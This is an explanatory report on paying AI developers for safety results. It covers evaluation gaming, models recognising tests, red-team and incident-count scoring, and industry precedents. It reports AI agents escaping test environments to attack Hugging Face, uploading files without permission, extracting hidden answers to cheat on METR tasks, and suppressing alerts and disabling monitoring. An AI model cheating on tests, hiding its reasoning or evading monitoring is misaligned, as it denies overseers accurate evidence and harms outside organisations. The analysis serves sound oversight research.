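Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score permanently and limiting how many versions a company can test at once, perhaps to three. A payer could go further and average all the results. Extra submissions would then make the average less noisy, and nobody would gain by selecting among them. Developers still need to compare versions while they work, but they can use questions that don't affect their pay.

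### Models that recognise tests

Even on a secret test, a model may behave well because it can tell that it is being tested. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study with OpenAI, compared an early and a late copy of a model from an experimental OpenAI training run. The run used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to make the model more capable, and it included no safety training. The researchers put both copies in situations where secretly breaking rules would help them reach a goal. The model's written reasoning explicitly mentioned being evaluated in 2.0% of samples from the early copy and 20.6% of samples from the late copy.

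OpenAI followed this up in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), which identifies the run as part of o3's training. Explicit recognition of safety tests stayed at zero when the model was taking capability tests, so the increase was concentrated in the tests a payer would want to use.

Apollo Research found that reasoning about being evaluated caused o3 to take fewer covert actions. Training against covert actions reduced o3's rate of them from 13% to 0.4% across 26 tests, but the share of samples in which it mentioned being evaluated rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from recognising the tests. A bonus for the lower rate would reward both genuine improvement and test recognition, in unknown proportions.

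The effect does not always make the model look safer. In several of OpenAI's tests, bad behaviour stayed common while reasoning about graders and oversight increased. A model can also guess wrongly about what the grader wants. In one test, which tempts the model to falsify a log, bad behaviour fell from 95.2% at the end of capability training to 0.7% in the released model, and reasoning about graders and oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had acquired better motives or had learned to leave this reasoning out of its written thoughts.

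Newer results suggest that the problem has persisted, although laboratories measure it in different ways. In *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, Apollo Research reports that GPT-5 reasoned about how it would be graded in 48% of samples. This category is broader than the one behind the 20.6% figure. *Evaluation Awareness* summarises the system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It reports that researchers found signs in the model's internal activity that it suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests.

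In its 2026 card for Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model says it is being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. Anthropic also describes the rate for Mythos 5 as significant, and adds that the model does not always say when it recognizes a test. The rate of such statements improved with Opus 4.6, but thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's warning that the model could often distinguish tests from real use without mentioning it. A contract that paid for fewer mentions would thus encourage developers to train models not to mention the tests they recognize.

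When a model recognises that it is being tested, this can raise every measure at once, much as a trick by the team would, but without anyone choosing it. Adding more tests helps little if the model recognises them all. Testers can make tests look more like ordinary use and report how often the model seemed to notice that it was being tested. If it seemed to notice often, the payer should give the score less weight.

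### When the scoring rule decides the payment

METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced models, showed how much can depend on one scoring rule when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. For example, instead of solving the task, it extracted hidden material that described the expected answer.

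| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as a failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as a success | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which are the most informative for a model this capable.

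Suppose an insurer charges a developer an extra $10 million for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours (the terms are invented). The developer would avoid the charge under METR's usual rule but pay it under either of the others. If the contract did not specify how to count cheating, the two sides could dispute the charge. The usual rule would also reward cheating in this contract, because it counts cheating as failure, so a model that cheated more would look less capable. Counting cheating as success would fix that but would reward cheating in any contract that pays for capability.

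METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It based its conclusion that Sol was not far beyond other leading models partly on other test results that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A board can reasonably use that kind of judgement when deciding on a release, but it can't be written into a pay formula.

METR also drew some reassurance from how easy Sol's bad behaviour was to see, since this suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. If future models misbehave much less, METR might worry more, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. A bonus for fewer detected failures could therefore reward a developer whose model has become safer or one whose model has learned to hide its failures.

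Simple scoring formulas can fail without any cheating. In R-Judge, about 53% of the records are unsafe, and the main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Wang and colleagues calculated that answering "unsafe" every time scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models tested. Averaging the accuracy on safe records with the accuracy on unsafe records lowers that strategy's score to 0.5, no better than guessing. But this average had a correlation of 0.71 with general knowledge, so paying for it may partly reward scale. The share of safe records labeled correctly had a correlation of only 0.16 with general knowledge, but a model could get a perfect score by answering "safe" every time. Before signing a contract, a payer should calculate how much giving the same answer every time would earn.

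The payer also needs a rule for scoring answers that the scoring program can't use. On InjecAgent, the share of usable answers ranged from 38.7% to 100%, depending on the model. A model at the bottom of that range that resisted half the attacks among its usable answers would score 50% if the payer ignored the unusable ones, 81% if the payer counted them as safe, and 19% if the payer counted them as successful attacks.

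### Three ways to score a red team

Payers can summarise a red-team exercise by the share of attacks that succeeded, the number of flaws found or the time experts needed to break a safeguard. Each of these measures depends on the attackers as well as the developer.

The attack success rate is the most common of these and the easiest to dilute. If 20 out of 100 skilled attacks succeed, the rate is 20%. If the testers add 900 weak attacks that all fail, the rate falls to 2%, although the system is as dangerous as before.

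A payer might instead require that no attack succeeds, but then the result depends on how many attacks the budget allows. Suppose each attack independently has a 0.5% chance of success if the developers did careful work and a 1% chance if they did not. These chances are invented, and the other terms come from the earlier red-team example, in which careful work costs the team 30.

| Attempts | Careful team passes | Careless team passes | Bonus needed | Expected pay |
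|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 90% | 642 | 611 |
| 100 | 61% | 37% | 125 | 76 |
| 300 | 22% | 5% | 173 | 38 |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 0.004% | 4,538 | 30 |

Ten attempts hardly distinguish the teams, so almost all the bonus money would reward luck. A thousand attempts distinguish them very well, but even a careful team would win the bonus only about once in 150 exercises, and few people would accept such a contract. A few hundred attempts suit this example. More skilled attackers, or attackers who can see how the safeguards work, would change the chances just as surely as more attempts would.

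The number of flaws found is harder to interpret, because a high count can result from a weak system or a diligent search. If testers found 60% of the 10 flaws in a strong system and 10% of the 30 flaws in a weak one, the counts would be 6 and 3, and the strong system would appear worse. Paying developers for low counts would also encourage them to hire testers who don't look very hard.

Two teams working separately can roughly estimate how many flaws they both missed, using a method biologists use to count wild animals. If one team finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and 6 of the flaws are the same, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6, or 20. Since the teams found 16 different flaws between them, about four remain undiscovered. The method assumes that the teams search independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. In practice both teams will find the obvious flaws, or use the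 same published attacks, so the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low.

Expert time is the most promising of the three for advanced models, because it can distinguish between systems that skilled attackers always break eventually. For example, the AI Security Institute found a 40-fold gap in expert time between two models.

A single time is still very noisy. If attackers have the same chance of success in every hour, the standard deviation of the time they need is as large as its average. Two equally strong systems could easily take 5 and 15 hours to break. There is about a 2% chance that a given one of them would last at least 40 times as long as the other, so even a gap that large is better evidence if several testers contributed to each figure. Averaging the times of five independent testers reduces the standard deviation to about 45% of the average. Payers should also record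 a team that gives up after 40 hours as "more than 40", since nobody knows how long it would have needed.

All three measures can reward a model that refuses almost everything, so the contract also needs a test of whether the model answers harmless requests. In its own comparison, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responded more safely than Sol to human attackers and made fewer unnecessary refusals. A payer should ask for both results, but would want someone outside OpenAI to obtain them.

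### What to fix before the test

The payer should choose the testers or give that choice to an independent body. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose standard terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also argue that auditors should set the measures instead of only checking the ones a company has selected. The developer should have a chance to correct factual errors but no say in the conclusion.

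The testers must also be free to report a bad result. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. METR understood informally that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions, but it warned against treating the evaluation as formal oversight. If pay depends on a test result, the payer should receive the full result directly from the testers, even if the public sees a shorter version.

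The contract has to identify the exact version of the system, including its safeguards, tools and any standing instructions. Singh and colleagues note that a model on the Arena leaderboard was not guaranteed to be the one customers could use. Anthropic reports that a gap between its models largely closed in practice once its safeguards were applied. Testing a model by itself therefore better measures the work of the people who trained it, while testing the complete product better shows what customers face. Brundage and colleagues recommend that findings lapse automatically when the conditions behind them change. For example, a test of a March version should not count toward a bonus for a version that gained access to customers' email in June.

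The red-team budget should specify the number of testers, their experience, their hours, how many attempts they can make, what they can see and when they stop. The testers' knowledge will still change from year to year, so the contract should also require them to attack an unchanged old model for comparison.

Finally, the developer must not have seen the test or built the model around it. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI created a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The difference is large, but OpenAI both designed the test and trained the model. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI updated the card to clarify which tests it had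 constructed after training, and to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Even with a new test, zero failures in 100 independent trials would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. The contract should therefore state how many trials are needed and how to treat cheating and unusable answers. It also needs a rule for results as uncertain as Sol's. For example, if the confidence interval includes the payment threshold, the payer could hold the money until a second team has tested the same version.

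## Do incident counts and records of safety work do better?

An incident count describes what real systems did, so a team can't improve it by practising on a test's questions. But someone has to notice each incident and then report it:

reported incidents = true incidents × share detected × share of those disclosed

Suppose a developer discloses every incident it detects. Last year it had 10 incidents and detected 40% of them, so it reported 4. This year better containment halves the incidents to 5, and better monitoring doubles the share detected to 80%, so it reports 4 again. If it had detected all 5, the reported count would have risen, and a payer might have concluded that safety was getting worse.

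Prevention and detection are both safety work, but prevention lowers the number of reported incidents while detection raises it. If a contract deducts $100,000 from a team's pay for each reported incident, and better monitoring adds two incidents to this year's report, the team loses $200,000 that it could have kept by leaving the monitoring alone.

### How much of a low count is luck?

Even a complete count of incidents varies by chance. If incidents happen independently and at a steady average rate, the yearly total follows a Poisson distribution. Suppose careful work leads to 2 incidents a year on average and careless work to 4. As in the earlier examples, careful work costs the team 30, and pay can't fall below zero.

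| Bonus for | Careful team earns it | Careless team earns it | Bonus needed | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incidents | 14% | 2% | 256 | 35 |
| One or fewer | 41% | 9% | 95 | 39 |
| Two or fewer | 68% | 24% | 68 | 46 |
| Three or fewer | 86% | 43% | 71 | 61 |

A bonus for two or fewer incidents goes to 24% of careless teams and misses 32% of careful ones. Despite these errors, it would cost the payer less than the 80 spent on the earlier bonus for passing a red-team exercise.

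Incomplete reporting is a more serious problem than noise. If a careless team reports only half of its incidents, chosen at random, its reported count averages 2 and has the same distribution as the count of a careful team that reports everything. The careless team then earns the bonus 68% of the time, and nobody could tell the two teams apart from their counts, however many years the counts covered.

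Counting incidents over a longer period reduces only the effect of luck. Over five years, the careful team averages 10 incidents and the careless one 20. If every incident were reported and teams with 14 or fewer got a bonus, 10% of careless teams would get it and 8% of careful teams would not. But few AI teams keep the same members and build the same kind of system for five years.

Five years is far too short to compare developers' risks of catastrophe. A developer with a 1% yearly risk has a 95% chance of getting through five years without one, and a developer with a 2% yearly risk has a 90% chance. A record without a catastrophe would have to last about 68 years to be twice as likely at the 1% risk as at the 2% risk.

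Workplace safety offers evidence on a much larger scale. Many US companies judge managers and contractors by their rate of injuries that need more than first aid, per 200,000 hours worked. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) analysed monthly records from ten construction companies and concluded that this rate is 96% to 98% random, meaning that the paper's best statistical model, fitted to a company's past rates, predicted the observed rate in only 2% to 4% of trials. Past rates predicted future ones reasonably well only with at least 100 months of data.

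A model that uses only past injury rates can fail because of luck or because the company changed its methods or type of work, so the result doesn't prove that safety work accounts for only 2% to 4% of injuries. The paper's simpler statistics are more convincing. One of its invented companies has 7 injuries in 980,000 hours, and another has 24 in 6 million hours. The first company's rate is almost twice as high (1.4 against 0.8), but the 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.69 to 2.95 and 0.54 to 1.19), so luck could easily explain the difference. A company would need about 300 million hours of work to report a rate of 1.0 to within 0.05 either way.

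Hallowell and colleagues also found no association between the injury rate and deaths, and the two appeared to have different causes. Deaths are rare enough that the study could have missed a weak link. Still, a board should not assume that an AI developer with few small incidents is unlikely to cause a disaster.

### Who found the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI learned that it had lost control of them only when Hugging Face told it days later, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which cites OpenAI's own account. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) dates OpenAI's announcement to July 21.

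Other cases took longer to come out. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring, and that company officials knew but chose not to disclose it. OpenAI acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a store of shared software, only after outsiders reported it. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes two cases in which models uploaded files to the internet without permission, and adds that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also disclosed incidents months late. Anthropic's cases date back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

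| Event | How it became public | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face alerted OpenAI, which then announced its role | Days |
| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki, spring 2026 | Reuters reported it in early September | Months |
| OpenAI model uploads a file so that it can cite it, October 2025 | OpenAI published a report in September 2026 | About 11 months |
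| OpenAI agents share files through the public internet, April 2026 | OpenAI published a report in September 2026 | About 5 months |
| Claude models breach three organisations, from April 2026 | Anthropic announced it on July 30 | Up to 4 months |

The delay was shortest when the victim, a technology company, noticed the attack itself. A count based on what developers had published by the end of June would have included none of the five events, although four had already begun.

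California sued OpenAI on November 16. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found.

The number's meaning depends on how it is described. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack on Hugging Face one of "80 known incidents" (quoted in Mint, *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*), and his office called it one of at least 80 "cyber incidents" (The Vanguard, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, 2026). But International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that nobody has separately confirmed 80 cyberattacks.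 The state complains that OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions about them, so outsiders cannot tell how many were serious.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said that since the attack OpenAI had published a technical report and an independent report, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the state's claims.

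If other laboratories have the same problem, part of OpenAI's count may reflect conditions that all of them face. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links to a report that misconfigurations by one testing firm, Irregular, led to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. A payer could correct for such shared causes by comparing developers, but only if they all count incidents in the same way, because a laboratory with fewer known incidents than OpenAI may just have kept worse records.

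The payer also has to decide what counts as one incident. About 700 agents allegedly took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which could be counted as one incident or as 700 unauthorised agents. A single flaw can affect many copies of a model at once, which makes a count of agents far noisier than the Poisson calculation assumes. A developer that runs ten times as many agents in tests will probably have more incidents, just as a larger construction company has more injuries, so a rate per million agent-hours would be fairer than a total.

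### What the law requires developers to report

A contract could borrow its definition of an incident from the law. By November 2025, only China, the European Union, California and South Korea required incident reporting specifically for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026).

California's law, SB 53, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition has four parts:

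- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes harm, where "catastrophic" means a single event that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

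Most of the 2026 events hurt nobody physically, so they could qualify only under the last part of SB 53's definition, by raising catastrophic risk enough. A bonus for having no reportable incidents under that law would therefore pay out almost every year.

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as a malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Under Article 73, providers of high-risk AI systems must generally report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within 10 days for a death and 2 days for disrupted infrastructure. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report "without undue delay". For these developers, the voluntary Code of Practice specifies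 similar deadlines and adds a 5-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. That category fits an attack like the one on Hugging Face much better than California's definition does.

These deadlines mostly run from when the developer discovers the incident. A developer that discovers an intrusion after a year and reports it the next day meets the deadline, while one that discovers it within an hour but reports it 16 days later misses it. Basing pay on the same rule would therefore reward developers for not looking for incidents.

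Vague definitions also let companies avoid reporting incidents. Wei and Heim cite research on US states that exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification laws. Companies then failed to report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key. When states closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. OpenAI likewise defended its silence about the German wiki partly by arguing that the episode was not a security incident.

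### Should severe incidents count for more?

A plain count treats an unauthorised file upload the same as a two-day attack on another company. Severity weights fix that, but they can add a lot of noise by making the score depend mostly on whether a severe incident happened that year. Suppose a careful team averages 2 incidents a year and a careless team averages 4. One incident in 20 is severe and counts as 100 points, while any other counts as 1. The careless team's expected score is then only about 0.4 standard deviations worse than the careful team's, measured by the year-to-year variation in the careful team's score. In a plain count, the gap is 1.4 standard deviations.

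If a severe incident counts as only 5 points, the gap is still 1.1 standard deviations. A payer could therefore use a few broad classes with modest weights. Someone other than the developer should assign the class, based on both the damage and what the system could plausibly have done. For example, if an agent obtained administrator access to a hospital's network and then stopped, it was only by luck that nobody was harmed.

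### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Wei and Heim cite a study in which 82% of the safety incidents a hospital recorded caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Another estimate is that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events.

Larger counts would solve the problem of luck. If the careful team had 100 near misses a year and the careless team 200, a cutoff of 145 would misclassify fewer than one team in 10,000. But a near miss is easy to hide because it has no victim to report it, and the careless team would again look careful if it reported only half of its near misses. If reporting more near misses earned a bonus, staff could report many trivial ones.

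Experience with voluntary reporting suggests that pay shouldn't depend on these counts. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA, rather than the aviation regulator, runs the system and removes reporters' names, and the regulator can't use the reports to punish anyone, with some exceptions. Even that protection isn't always enough to get companies to join. When American railways copied the system, only 23 of about 800 companies took part.

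Wei and Heim explain that systems meant for learning and systems meant to hold companies to account usually need opposite rules, since the prospect of a penalty discourages people from reporting. The California lawsuit illustrates this conflict, because the state's figure of 80 comes from OpenAI's own admission and the state is now seeking penalties of $2,500 for each violation it proves. The state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from raising safety concerns, which would lower the share of incidents that could be counted. Prosecutors have good reasons to use such evidence, but other developers may decide it is safer not to keep a list.

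### Time to detect and disclose

A payer can measure the delay from an incident to its detection and the delay from detection to disclosure. Both depend directly on work the developer controls, and better monitoring shortens the first delay instead of making the result look worse. If the victim's computers recorded the intrusion, the payer can also check when it began without relying on the developer.

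An average disclosure delay is easy to manipulate because it includes only incidents that become known. If a developer discloses two incidents after 10 days and a third after 330, its average is 117 days. If it never discloses the third, its average is 10. The payer should therefore charge much more for an incident that outsiders find first. If outsiders discover one in five concealed incidents, the charge for those must be more than five times the charge for a self-reported incident to make concealment more expensive on average.

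In September 2026, OpenAI introduced its own deadlines in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, where "misalignment" covers behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within 6 business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, but sets no fixed time for complex ones. That flexibility is sensible because investigators sometimes need months. In a pay contract, though, the developer could avoid deadlines for its worst cases by calling them complex. An outsider should decide how each case is classified, or the contract could require a short first notice for every case and allow the explanation to follow later.

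Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that the framework commits OpenAI to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain". OpenAI published six reports with the framework, but warned that they were not a complete account and should not be used to judge how often such behaviour occurs. Basing pay on the number of reports would ignore that warning.

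### Monitoring coverage

Coverage is the share of AI agents' activity that a developer records and checks. NPR reported that after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. Unlike an incident count, a coverage measure could have revealed that gap before anything went wrong.

A developer can monitor 99% of its agents' activity and still miss the most dangerous part. The other 1% might be the tests in which the developer removes a model's safeguards and asks the model to break into computers. The payer should set separate monitoring targets for the most dangerous activity, and check what the monitoring catches as well as how much it covers.

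One way to check is to plant harmless imitations of unauthorised behaviour without telling the monitoring staff. If they flag 16 of 20, the detection rate is about 80%, and a count of 4 real incidents suggests a true total of about 5. With only 20 planted events, the detection rate could plausibly be from 56% to 94%, so the total could be from 4 to 7. The planted events must also resemble real ones, because if they are too obvious, the estimated detection rate will be too high and the estimated total too low.

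Unlike construction companies, AI developers have to monitor agents that may interfere with the monitoring. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press. Research the company published later found that more capable models were harder to supervise. So as a developer's models improve, its incident count could fall because the models get better at avoiding detection, even if no one at the company hides anything.

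Outside evaluators could measure coverage independently. ITPro reports that OpenAI has agreed to give four organisations access to its internal systems. METR will assess monitoring as well as alignment during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. If the evaluators are free to report what they find, a payer could use such an assessment to check the developer's figures, but would learn little about the rest of the company from one training run.

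### Time to fix

Once someone reports a flaw, the payer can measure how long the developer takes to fix it. This provides more data than counting incidents, since a red team may find dozens of flaws in a year. The developer may respond by fixing easy flaws first, so the payer should also track how many serious ones remain unfixed after, say, 30 days.

The word "fixed" also needs a definition. A company can often repair faulty software with a patch, but Wei and Heim note that AI safety problems may not be as easy to solve in the model itself. A team could block the exact wording a tester used while every variation still works. The tester should therefore attack the same weakness in new ways, and the repair time should be counted until those attacks fail.

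### Paying for work as well as results

Time records and coverage measure inputs, the work that goes into safety, while incidents are an output. The economist Michael Raith found in *Specific Knowledge and Performance Measurement* (2008) that the best contract generally uses both. Pay based on inputs depends less on luck, but people have a reason to use what they know about which inputs matter only when they are paid for output.

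Suppose a team has 100 hours to review the logs of two AI agents. The team knows which agent is more dangerous, but the payer doesn't. Each hour spent on the dangerous agent prevents 0.02 incidents on average, and each hour on the other prevents 0.002. The dangerous agent's logs are more tedious, and the team would need an extra $5 an hour to be equally willing to read them. If the payer offers only an hourly rate, the team reads the other agent's logs and prevents 0.2 incidents on average.

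Suppose the payer now deducts $300 for each incident. An hour on the dangerous agent saves the team $6 on average, and an hour on the other agent saves $0.60. The difference of $5.40 is just enough to make the team switch to the dangerous agent, which prevents 2 incidents instead of 0.2. The team earns $10,000 for the work at $100 an hour, so the deduction adds little risk to its pay. The deduction also gives the team less reason to hide an incident than a large bonus would.

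Critics object that paying for process records rewards paperwork. A team paid by the hour could leave the logs open without reading them, and a team paid for completed reviews could rush through them. Legal risk may make the records even less useful, because companies that expect to be sued sometimes deliberately write less down. The objection is a good reason not to pay for training sessions, meetings or documents, but it applies less to work that an outsider can test, for example by planting a test event or attacking a repaired flaw.

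Paying for fast repairs can reward the wrong team, even when the records are honest. A developer that releases a model with 40 serious flaws and fixes each in two days has a better repair record than one that releases a model with 4 and fixes each in five days. But the first developer's customers face ten times as many flaws and four times as much total exposure, measured as the number of flaws multiplied by the days each stays open (80 flaw-days against 20). A payer could reduce this problem by using flaw-days as the measure, but someone would still have to look for flaws that nobody has reported.

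## What happened when other industries tied pay to safety?

Drilling companies, aircraft makers, power utilities and hospitals have all had money tied to safety measures. Most of them changed several other things at the same time, so it is hard to tell what the money achieved. The best evidence comes from American hospitals, where researchers could compare harms that carried a penalty with harms that did not. Most of these studies found little or no benefit from the penalties.

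### Transocean's bonuses for 2010

Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon, the rig that exploded on April 20, 2010, while drilling the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico for BP. Eleven people died, nine of them Transocean employees. The company still told its shareholders that 2010 was its "best year in safety performance", according to Dittrick's *Transocean executives to donate safety bonuses*.

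The claim was defensible by the company's own measures. Transocean (2011) told the Securities and Exchange Commission in a letter that safety made up 25% of executives' annual bonus, split equally between two rates. The first was injuries per 200,000 hours worked, which construction companies also use. The second was points per 200,000 hours worked, with each incident scored by the harm it could have done, from 1 for minor first aid to 30 for a death.

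| Year | Injury rate | Potential severity rate | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 0.86 | 43.5 | 2 |
| 2009 | 0.77 | 41.5 | 4 |
| 2010 | 0.74 | 35.4 | 9 |

The injury and severity rates both improved every year while deaths rose from two to nine. The severity rate for 2008 uses the method the company adopted in 2009. In 2010 the injury rate narrowly missed its target of 0.73 and the severity rate beat its target of 38.0, so the formula awarded 115% of the target amount for safety.

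The severity rate was meant to capture dangerous events, but the worst one in the company's history barely changed it. Transocean's staff worked 40.4 million hours that year. Even if the company counted each of the nine deaths separately, the deaths added only 270 points to a total of 7,133, or about 1.3 to the rate. The company would still have beaten its target if each death had counted double. The managers responsible for each rig also assigned the points themselves, subject to company review.

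The board's pay committee then used its discretion to set the payout for the injury rate to zero because of the deaths at Macondo. It left the severity payout in place, so executives received 67.4% of the target amount for safety. The committee had been stricter in the two previous years. It cancelled the safety payout in 2008 after two deaths, and the entire annual bonus in 2009 after four deaths in different parts of the world. Dittrick reports that the executives said they would donate their safety bonuses to the families of the Macondo victims.

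The safety payout made up more than a third of the 2010 bonus, because the cash-flow and construction targets paid nothing. Most of the rest came from installing new business software. But the bonus was a small part of total pay. Steven Newman, the chief executive, had a salary of $900,000, a target bonus of the same size and a target share award of $5.4 million, so the safety target was worth about 3% of his target pay.

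### Why injuries did not predict the blowout

The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates industrial accidents, distinguishes personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns events such as falls and crushed fingers, many of which protective equipment can prevent. Process safety means keeping flammable or toxic material under control. According to the CSB's *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 3* (2016), BP and Transocean both measured and rewarded personal safety, achieved low injury rates and focused less on process safety.

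A warning came on March 8, six weeks before the explosion, when oil or gas unexpectedly entered the well, an event drillers call a kick, and the crew was slow to respond. BP required its staff to report such events in its incident system, but nobody did, and the BP manager in charge did not know about the requirement. Transocean wrote a short report that identified no corrective actions. CSB suggests how quickly a crew responds to a kick as a possible process-safety measure. A bonus based on response time would have given both companies a reason to look at what happened on March 8.

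CSB lists other accidents that followed good injury records. In 2004, BP's chief executive praised the Texas City refinery for its "best year ever" in safety, and an explosion there killed 15 workers in March 2005. A Tesoro refinery won a national safety award a few weeks before an explosion there killed seven people in 2010. These examples show that a low injury rate doesn't rule out a disaster, but not that the two are unrelated, because CSB investigates accidents and has no reason to list the many refineries with low injury rates that never exploded. There is also no direct evidence that Transocean's bonus plan caused anyone to neglect the well.

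### Boeing changed its plan twice in about a year

On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 Max 9 in flight. Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the bolts meant to hold the panel in place. That March, the company told staff that safety and quality measures would determine 60% of the annual bonus in its commercial aircraft division, as reported in Aviation News Online's *60% of Boeing annual incentive payout to be based on safety*. Employees also had to complete courses on product safety and quality to qualify for any bonus.

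One of Boeing's new measures tracked "traveled work", meaning jobs that workers do out of their planned order, which AJOT describes as a contributor to the blowout. Managers can count these jobs every week, and the count can rise or fall long before anyone is hurt. However, a factory could game the measure by changing the official order of the jobs.

Boeing's top executives lost pay mainly through one-off decisions. Fortune (2024) reports that departing chief executive Dave Calhoun declined a $2.8 million bonus. The board also reduced executives' new share awards in line with the fall in the share price since the accident.

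The higher weight did not last. Reuters reports that Boeing based 2025 bonuses for more than 100,000 employees on company-wide results, with 80% for financial performance and 20% shared between safety, quality and how well its programmes were run. The earlier 60% weight on safety and quality had applied only to the division that built the aircraft, and for staff there it fell to less than 20%. The new chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, wanted business units to cooperate more, which common targets may encourage.

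Nobody can say how Boeing's 2024 bonus plan affected safety. In the same period, regulators limited production of the 737 Max and inspected the factories more closely, Boeing changed its leadership, and a strike stopped production for weeks. Any of these could have affected the number of defects as much as the bonus did.

### California makes the pay plan a condition

California took a different approach after power lines belonging to Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) started a fire in 2018 that killed 85 people. Under section 8389 of the California Public Utilities Code, a utility can get a yearly safety certificate only if its executive pay structure promotes safety as a priority and a state office has approved it. The utility also needs, among other things, an approved wildfire plan and a board committee whose members have relevant safety experience.

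The law requires measurable and enforceable targets but sets no minimum weight for safety. It mentions basing all incentive pay on safety, and cancelling all of it if the utility causes a catastrophic fire that kills someone, but requires neither. The state office, Energy Safety, approves the structure of the pay but not the amounts.

The certificate helps a utility recover its costs after a fire, because the state presumes that a certified utility acted reasonably unless someone raises serious doubt about its conduct. This gives shareholders a financial reason to accept a safety-based pay plan, when they might otherwise resist weaker profit incentives.

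A certificate is only a record of process. When the state renewed PG&E's certificate in January 2022, Energy Safety (2022) stressed that renewal did not mean the company had taken every possible step to prevent fires. Earlier that month, the state's fire agency had concluded that PG&E's equipment caused the Dixie Fire, which burned nearly a million acres in 2021.

The effect of the pay rule is hard to isolate here too, because the same law required fire-prevention plans, and utilities trimmed trees, replaced equipment and cut off power in dry, windy weather. Power cuts also show a problem with paying only for fewer fires, since they prevent fires but leave people without refrigeration or medical equipment.

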